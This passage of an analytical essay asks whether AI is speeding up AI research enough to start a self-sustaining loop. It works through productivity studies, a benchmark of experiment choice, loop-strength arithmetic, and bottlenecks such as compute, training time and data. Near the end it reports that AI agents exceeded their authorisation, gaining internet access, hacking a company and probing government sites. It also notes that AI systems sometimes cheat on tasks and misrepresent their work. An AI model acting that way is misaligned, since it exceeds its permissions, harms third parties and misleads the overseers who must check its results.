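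Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10, and only part of the gap is easy to explain. Kwa used data from the spring, when the models were weaker, and counted only coding. But if AI's gains outside coding are small, more of METR's figure must come from something other than AI.

### What people say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her guess of ten. Such self-reports have a poor record. From February to June 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

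The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown no longer applies. Developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, and this has become harder to measure. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably gain the most from it, so without them the measured benefit is too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

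METR therefore turned to surveys, and in one published in May (METR, 2026) it asked people how much AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial had found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the comparison is some reason to discount the later answers too.

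Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things they would never have done by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as making an interactive diagram of a project's tasks or redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. Someone who makes such a diagram in ten minutes instead of four hours is 24 times as fast at that task, but the project hardly benefits.

Companies' internal surveys have extra problems. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". These faults could just as easily lead to underestimating a speed-up as overestimating it.

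### Choosing experiments

AI can also speed up research without making anyone work faster, by wasting less computing power on uninformative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste directly. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and protecting a model against hostile prompts.

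Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or NVIDIA. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

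The models' final scores have doubled relative to the experts' every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but their final results have improved more slowly.

None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was missing from the published literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive, but it does show that the experts were better at judging evidence. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

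Real research seldom has a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts also did not attempt the tasks with the scoring hidden. If Opus 5.5's multiplier also fell by half, it would be 1.15, about level with the best expert.

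A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect on the research loop as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Under the rule of thumb Kwa uses, that would make research about 45% faster, while a multiplier of 1.15 would make it only 6% faster. Both figures assume that quickly marked single-chip tasks resemble the large parallel experiments at AI companies. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. Still, better experiments could account for part of the gap between Kwa's estimate and Cotra's.

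### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have caught up with an earlier advance. In a comment on METR's assessment, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short notes, they point out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, which ordinary ECI scores show without any internal data. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration could have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

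This is the most serious alternative to METR's account. It fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since a company that is catching up can accelerate much more than the industry does. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. A lasting increase in pace isn't evidence against it, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and was well placed to test the idea, but outsiders can't see what it found. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart over time, because a single advance would leave Anthropic improving at a steady, faster rate, whereas help from AI should grow as the models get better.

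A single unusually large model may also explain much of the trend. Todd had suggested in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview's high score might reflect a one-off increase in training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much one model could affect the estimate at that time. Anthropic's pace had risen 1.86-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with the next release, Opus 4.6.

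The later data weaken the idea that there was only a jump, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz explains that the released models alone can still be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. METR's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there could have been both a jump and faster growth afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this matched the scores quite well. If so, AI could still be speeding up research, though by less than METR's headline figure suggests.

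Discoveries outside the companies provide a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. For *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records up to August 2026 and looked for changes in the rate of discovery. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results, which are harder to count, had accelerated somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

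Of these, optimisations are the closest to making AI more efficient, so a very large speed-up in research by August should probably have had some visible effect on them. The evidence is limited because companies have good reason to keep their best methods secret. The study also came out before the autumn's mathematical results, including OpenAI's October release.

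## When the research loop would sustain itself

AI can make research faster without starting a process that keeps accelerating. With a fixed number of chips and people, research keeps accelerating only if each round speeds up the next, even though researchers use up the easier ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues work out the exact condition for this.

### Three links in a chain

Their basic model has two feedbacks. Each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find, at least if AI research resembles most industries that economists have studied. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can do more research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the second feedback outweighs the first, which depends on three quantities.

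The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. A return of 1 means a company must double its effort to double efficiency. The faster ideas get harder to find, the lower the return.

The response of effort to ability is how much more research the same staff and chips produce when the models improve. Finally, the response of ability to efficiency is how much better a model the company can train on its existing chips once its algorithms improve. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop:

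loop strength = return to research × response of effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency

Progress keeps accelerating if the result is above 1. Suppose it is 0.6 and someone finds a method that raises efficiency by 10%. The better models then do enough extra research to add another 6%, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. If the result is 1, each gain leads to another of the same size, and if it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

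A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress while the supply of chips and staff keeps growing. If that growth is steady, a loop of strength s in the model eventually multiplies the pace of efficiency gains by 1 / (1 − s), so a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace and two-thirds triples it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one. That requires efficiency to improve about three times as fast as before, but even a speed-up that large does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

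### Three runs of the loop

A simple simulation makes the threshold visible. Chips and human staff stay fixed, and the return to research is 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. The first doubling takes eight months, close to the recent rate. After each doubling, better AI multiplies the company's research output by 2 to the power of the loop strength:

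time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 / 2^(loop strength)

At a strength of 0.6, research output rises 1.52-fold after the first doubling, but the second doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 8 × 2 / 1.52 = 10.6 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 10.6 months | 8 months | 6.1 months |
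| Third | 13.9 months | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| Fifth | 24.3 months | 8 months | 2.6 months |
| Tenth | 97 months | 8 months | 0.7 months |
| All ten | 31 years | 6 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months |

The first run fizzles out, the second grows steadily and the third explodes. If nothing stopped the third run, it would fit infinitely many doublings into 33 months. A real process would reach some limit first, such as the time it takes to train a model.

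After twelve months, though, efficiency has risen by similar amounts in all three runs: 2.8-fold in the first, threefold in the second and 3.3-fold in the third. Crossing the threshold would therefore hardly change the first year if research started at today's pace. An explosion within a year also needs a much faster start. If research began five times as fast, the third run would finish all ten doublings in just over six months. At today's pace, those gains would take more than six years.

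The human population once grew like the third run. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reports that the population took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people came up with more ideas for growing food, which supported even more people. The report also notes that returns of this kind eventually diminish.

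*RSI Simulator*, a web game from the investment firm Paradigm, lets players explore richer versions of the economists' model. Paradigm chose the game's settings for teaching, so the outcomes are not forecasts.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research staff and chips that produced it. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

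To link efficiency to ability, they use a figure of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in effective compute. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that strength, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

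The actual gain is much harder to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If that gain was spread evenly over the 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That is about 0.6 of the 15% per point that the loop needs to sustain itself.

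The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes people's work, which has a weight of only 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule of thumb, so four times as much labour yields only about twice as much research. But other changes to the inputs push the result up:

| Inputs | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Central values of Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 |
| AI doubled research effort over the 16 points instead of quadrupling it | 0.3 |
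| Total research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold | 0.4 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, and a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute adds only 4 ECI points | 0.7 |

The fourth row uses tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess for the whole training process. But combining it with 6.5 points per step predicts much faster growth in the index than Epoch AI has measured. The last row avoids this conflict and falls below the threshold again.

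Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The main reason is that 9% is an average, but the condition depends on how much the next point adds. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by 1.6% each and the last eight by 17% each, the total increase would still be fourfold, but the loop would already be above the threshold.

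The response has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither early model was of much use in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so nearly all this use was new. This growth suggests that AI has become far more valuable to researchers, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than the rate used in the calibration. If efficiency does not improve faster to match, the return to research is below 1.

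### Naam's lower estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. By the economists' central estimate, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the economists' model, so they probably disagree about its inputs.

A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two terms keep their central values, each ECI point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, compared with the economists' 9%. Over the 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times.

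Cunningham and colleagues describe a spending-based way to estimate this term that can give equally low results. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in an input that takes a tenth of the budget should add about 0.1% to research effort. Older evidence suggests that improving a model by one point has about the same effect as adding 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. If running them takes a tenth of the budget, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is the range Naam's conclusion requires. The tenth is illustrative, because the companies have not published the real share.

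The spending method also implies that the loop would get stronger as AI researchers take up more of the budget, because each improvement in the models would then affect more of the research. If a one-point gain is worth 30% more computing power, the loop would reach the threshold once running AI researchers took about half the budget. If the gain is worth only 15%, the loop would fall just short even if they took the whole budget.

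For the models of early 2026, a strength near Naam's range looks more plausible than 0.6. Respondents to METR's May survey said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If research effort rose by the same factor over the 16 points, the loop's strength was 0.14 to 0.28. But the models have improved considerably since then, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

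Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's other arguments. Naam cites OpenAI's data as showing that AI automates only short pieces of research. Naam also argues that each gain in ability produces a smaller gain in speed, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic has weakened that argument.

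Smith also reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out. In the simulation, every doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and the loop still explodes if research output more than doubles each time.

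In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects them to become good at AI research early because its results are easy to measure. Methods that work on narrow goals often turn out to be general. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel predicts that within a year of a system roughly like GPT-7 or GPT-8 appearing, AI will progress as much as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

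If Patel is right, the effect of AI ability on research effort will rise steeply, as AI's usefulness in mathematics did in 2026. An average over the past two years can't rule out such a rise. But Patel's prediction is about models that don't exist yet, so it doesn't contradict Naam's estimate of the loop's present strength. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a middle position, expecting at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff, because friction weakens the loop.

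### What the history of software suggests

The calculation changes if AI takes over all the research. In the simplest version used in recent models, Ord explains, the number of AI researchers a company can run equals its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency therefore doubles the number of researchers. If research depends only on labour, research effort doubles too, and the loop's strength equals the return to research.

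Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this return from several areas of machine learning and computer science by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Software probably improved faster, which puts the return above 1. If AI could do all the research, the first such systems might then produce dramatically better ones within months, without new chips.

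The comparison depends heavily on how fast the research workforce grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the return is 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2) with twofold staff growth and 1 with threefold growth. The historical record therefore puts the loop near the threshold or somewhat above it.

Estimates that count only people as research input may also overstate the return, because researchers had more chips for experiments every year. If labour has a weight of 0.55, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 46%. Even a return of 1.6 would then give a loop strength of 0.9. But Ord notes that these models count only gains in efficiency. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, so the models may understate how fast progress could be.

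In a study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated AI progress after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from growth in computing power, and they hold computing power fixed in the simulation. Matching three years of ordinary progress therefore requires six years' worth of the usual software improvements.

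Davidson and Houlden think AI progress would probably become more than three times as fast at first, and that returns are probably high enough to keep it from slowing down before it has made three years' worth of progress at the normal rate. They consider ten years of progress in one year plausible but unlikely. According to Forethought's summary, that would require room for software to become more than ten billion times as efficient, with returns staying favourable until AI gets close to the limit. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a 10³⁰-fold gain or a new kind of AI that improves without needing much more effective compute.

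A reasonable test of an explosion is five years of progress in one year, which falls between the outcome they consider likely and the one they consider unlikely. Both judgements apply only once AI does all of the research.

### Full automation and the threshold

Once AI can do all AI research, progress could suddenly speed up, because a company would no longer depend on a few hundred or a few thousand people. This would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion, though people often assume it would. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next.

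The jump in efficiency could be large even with a weak loop. In the simulation, if full automation makes research five times as fast but leaves the loop at a strength of 0.6, efficiency rises 22-fold in the first year, equal to 2.8 normal years of gains. In the second year it rises only 3.8-fold, or 1.2 normal years, as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Greenblatt reached a similar result with a more detailed model. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports his finding that a return of 0.7, which is too low for a runaway, still gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with no new chips. Forethought's later *Speed-up calculator* covers such cases but assumes that computing power also keeps growing. People could therefore see several years of AI progress in one year and still not know whether the loop could sustain itself.

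The loop could also pass the threshold before full automation. Suppose the return to research is 2, and 60% of research effort comes from AI labour that grows in proportion to efficiency, with the rest coming from people and other inputs. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) models the whole economy and finds a much lower threshold. AI workers raise output, which pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. AI also speeds up research on both software and hardware. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production.

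The 13% figure assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest of the economy. The economists expect such bottlenecks, though they show that growth could still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Near the threshold, growth might take many decades to explode. In an example that ignores these bottlenecks, with full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

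## What could slow the loop: experiments, training time, data and judgement

Even if AI could do all the thinking in AI research, the loop would still have to wait for experiments, training runs, new data and human decisions. Fitting five years of progress into one would take a 29,000-fold gain in efficiency, which would take a little over nine years at the usual threefold a year (ln 29,000 / ln 3). An obstacle that keeps research below about nine times its usual speed therefore rules out an explosion within a year, even if progress is still much faster than today.

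### Experiments and the chips they need

AI researchers find out what works mostly by running experiments, which require chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using 5% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they use 20% more, it is 2. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output.

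Tom Davidson applies the standard formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour both start at 1, today's level. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7, and since the elasticity equals 1 / (1 − ρ), ρ is about −0.4. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, the labour term falls from 0.5 to 0.08 while the compute term stays at 0.5. The pace is then 0.58^(−2.5), or 3.9 times today's. With unlimited labour, the pace is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times today's.

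| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

At the manufacturing figure, no amount of extra labour brings research to nine times its present speed. At an elasticity of 0.83, reaching that speed takes about 500 times the labour, and at 2.58 it takes only 22 times. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. A small difference in the elasticity therefore determines whether an explosion is possible.

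### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

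They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as the leading models do, so that researchers need near-frontier experiments, tests close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest run grows 100-fold. A test at 1% of the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Measured this way, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of staff, yet the companies did not replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

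We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The favourable estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

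In a software explosion, the number of chips stays fixed. How much this slows progress depends on whether researchers need experiments nearly as large as frontier training runs. The number of those experiments is fixed too, but smaller ones need less compute as algorithms improve. A company that needs half the compute to train a model of a given ability can run twice as many tests at that level.

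Davidson argues from history that small experiments are enough to sustain algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This argument is weaker than it seems, because part of that progress depended on ever larger training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making its runs larger.

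Davidson's other arguments are better. Estimates from manufacturing describe what happens when a firm has perhaps twice as many workers per machine, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas the loop would produce smarter and faster workers, who could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In 2025 Forethought put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. It defined an explosion as a rise in effective compute of at least 100,000-fold, or close to five years of progress, in under a year without new hardware.

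### Discoveries that only show up at scale

Small experiments are a poor guide to methods that help only in large models. In a podcast, Forethought's James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments.

Suppose a company has 4,000 researchers and 400,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, or 100 for each researcher. If four million AI researchers share the same chips, each gets a tenth of a chip. A tenth of a chip can do about 10²⁰ useful calculations in a month, less than a five-thousandth of what it took to train Chinchilla. If the AI researchers pooled their chips, they could test only about 700 ideas a month at Chinchilla's scale, and they couldn't finish even one test a month at Grok 4's.

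The Transformer would probably have passed a small test anyway, because its advantage over the older design was already growing in the small models that Gundlach's team trained, and a careful researcher could have seen the trend. A method that gives no gain in small models and a twofold gain in large ones would be much easier to miss. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve the extrapolations.

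Davidson concedes that this problem could stop an explosion. If algorithmic progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, the return to research would also halve. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of that return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Halving these estimates gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

### How many generations fit into a year

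Training a leading model takes about three months. If each run starts the day the last one ends, four generations fit into a year. To make five years of progress in that year, each model would have to be almost as far ahead of its predecessor as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each run took one month, each of the twelve models would need only about a third of that lead.

Shorter training runs produce less capable models. A one-month run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold change in compute, the model scores about 7 points lower, which is roughly half a year of recent progress. A threefold gain in efficiency makes up for the loss. The loss occurs only once, when the company switches to shorter runs. After that, it can use its new discoveries every month.

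Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) calculates how much retraining slows the loop. Its central assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, which the company then can't use to improve the model. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer.

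The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulated this case, starting with software that improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before ability becomes infinite in the model.

| Feedback | No retraining needed | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
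| Weaker | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Middle | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Very strong | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These dates are for infinite progress, so five years' worth of progress would arrive earlier. Still, three-month training runs could easily delay an explosion beyond one year. They would not prevent it, because the runs get shorter as efficiency improves.

Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better instructions and tools, making it cheaper to run, or continuing the later stages of training on the same base model. Reasoning training shows that the later stages can add a lot, but developers may eventually need a new base model and another long training run.

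### Data inside the loop

An explosion would need better training data than people can supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, argues that the amount of data is not the main difficulty, because better algorithms need less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Improving data quality is harder. Companies now do it by filtering the web, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into practice tasks. These methods all draw on things people already know or have built. Once AI is better than the best people, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes time and computing power.

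New inventions cause another problem, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read a vast number of explanations and discussions of it, and programs that use it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material exists. The system can write up its discovery, but models learn poorly from a handful of documents. It could therefore be worse than human researchers at working with its own new methods, even if it matches them on older ones.

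Davidson expects these problems to slow each step by a similar proportion, so that progress still accelerates. Suppose three generations of models would take four, two and one months. If each takes 50% longer, they take six, three and one and a half months, and the total rises from 7 months to 10.5. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time. Doubling it here would bring the total to 14 months, so even a delay that Davidson considers minor could push the total past a year.

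The equal handicap is an assumption, though. If good data became harder to create at each level, the three steps might take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long. Each would then last six months, so the steps would not speed up. There is no evidence yet on how hard it is to make good training data far above human level, because nobody has had to do it across the whole of AI research.

A lack of data could also delay the start of the loop. There is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers decide what to try. If skills learned from checkable problems don't carry over to research, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Davidson accepts that this might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

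### Strong in the laboratory, weak outside it

A loop that runs inside a data centre might produce a system that is superhuman at AI research and mediocre at much else. AI research gives quick feedback, but Chan and colleagues point out that fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and noisier feedback from the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours by practising in simulation. Clinical trials and negotiations cannot be repeated millions of times in a few hours.

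Davidson replies that people confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to do string theory. AI researchers could use mathematics and code to develop a method that learns from few examples, then test it on tasks such as using accounting software, computer games and old government IT systems. If it worked on all of those, it would probably work for office tasks too.

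The system would still need examples from each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Companies may refuse to share this data because it contains what makes them better than their competitors. Davidson expects exclusive deals to solve this in competitive industries, and guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

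That reply is persuasive about what AI could eventually learn, but even on that account the wider abilities would come later. If the explosion took most of a year, AI far better than people at most real work would arrive in the second year. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay, adds that companies learn what their models can and can't do by putting them to use, which happens only as fast as customers, courts and regulators act.

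The loop could also weaken if AI's skills are too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at certain kinds of optimisation without getting better at every kind of algorithmic improvement. For example, a system might become very good at speeding up code but remain poor at inventing new training data. Progress would then slow once the work it was good at ran out.

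### Research taste and human checking

Good judgement matters a lot in a field where experiments are expensive. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. If AI has only average judgement, running more copies of it may do little to make up for that, because the copies compete for the same chips.

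Taste does not look like a permanent barrier, since the best model already used chips more efficiently than the best human expert on TasteVal's small, clearly scored tasks. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so someone has to check the results.

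Human review limits the speed of research even when it takes little time today. Suppose a project takes 20 days of work and two days of review. If AI did the work instantly, the project would still take two days, so research could go at most 11 times as fast. That is just above the ninefold speed-up an explosion requires. If the review took three days, the maximum speed-up would be less than eightfold. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that when AI does 95% of a process, the last 5% can determine the overall speed. In that case, the maximum speed-up is 20-fold.

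These limits move as AI takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. Making AI researchers cheaper helps less and less when people are the bottleneck. Suppose people must do 20% of the work, so research can go at most five times as fast. If doubling the level of technology halves that share, the limit rises to ten times. If it only reduces the share to 18%, the limit rises to about 5.6 times, however many AI researchers the company can run.

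The need for human judgement could therefore delay an explosion by years if a few important tasks prove hard to automate. It would prevent one only if AI could never do some essential task.

### Pauses and approval

People can also slow the loop on purpose, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. During a security test that summer, about 1,200 of its internal agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed that work piece by piece.

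On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller tests. It said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The news came just after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI develops. It later resumed training, with no internet access for its leading models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training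 with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Two weeks in summer and eleven days in autumn add up to about 7% of a year, too little to stop an explosion. The new monitoring may slow research more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. If it covered all AI researchers, the same chips could run about 17% fewer of them, which would slow research by about 10% under the rule of thumb that weights labour at 0.55.

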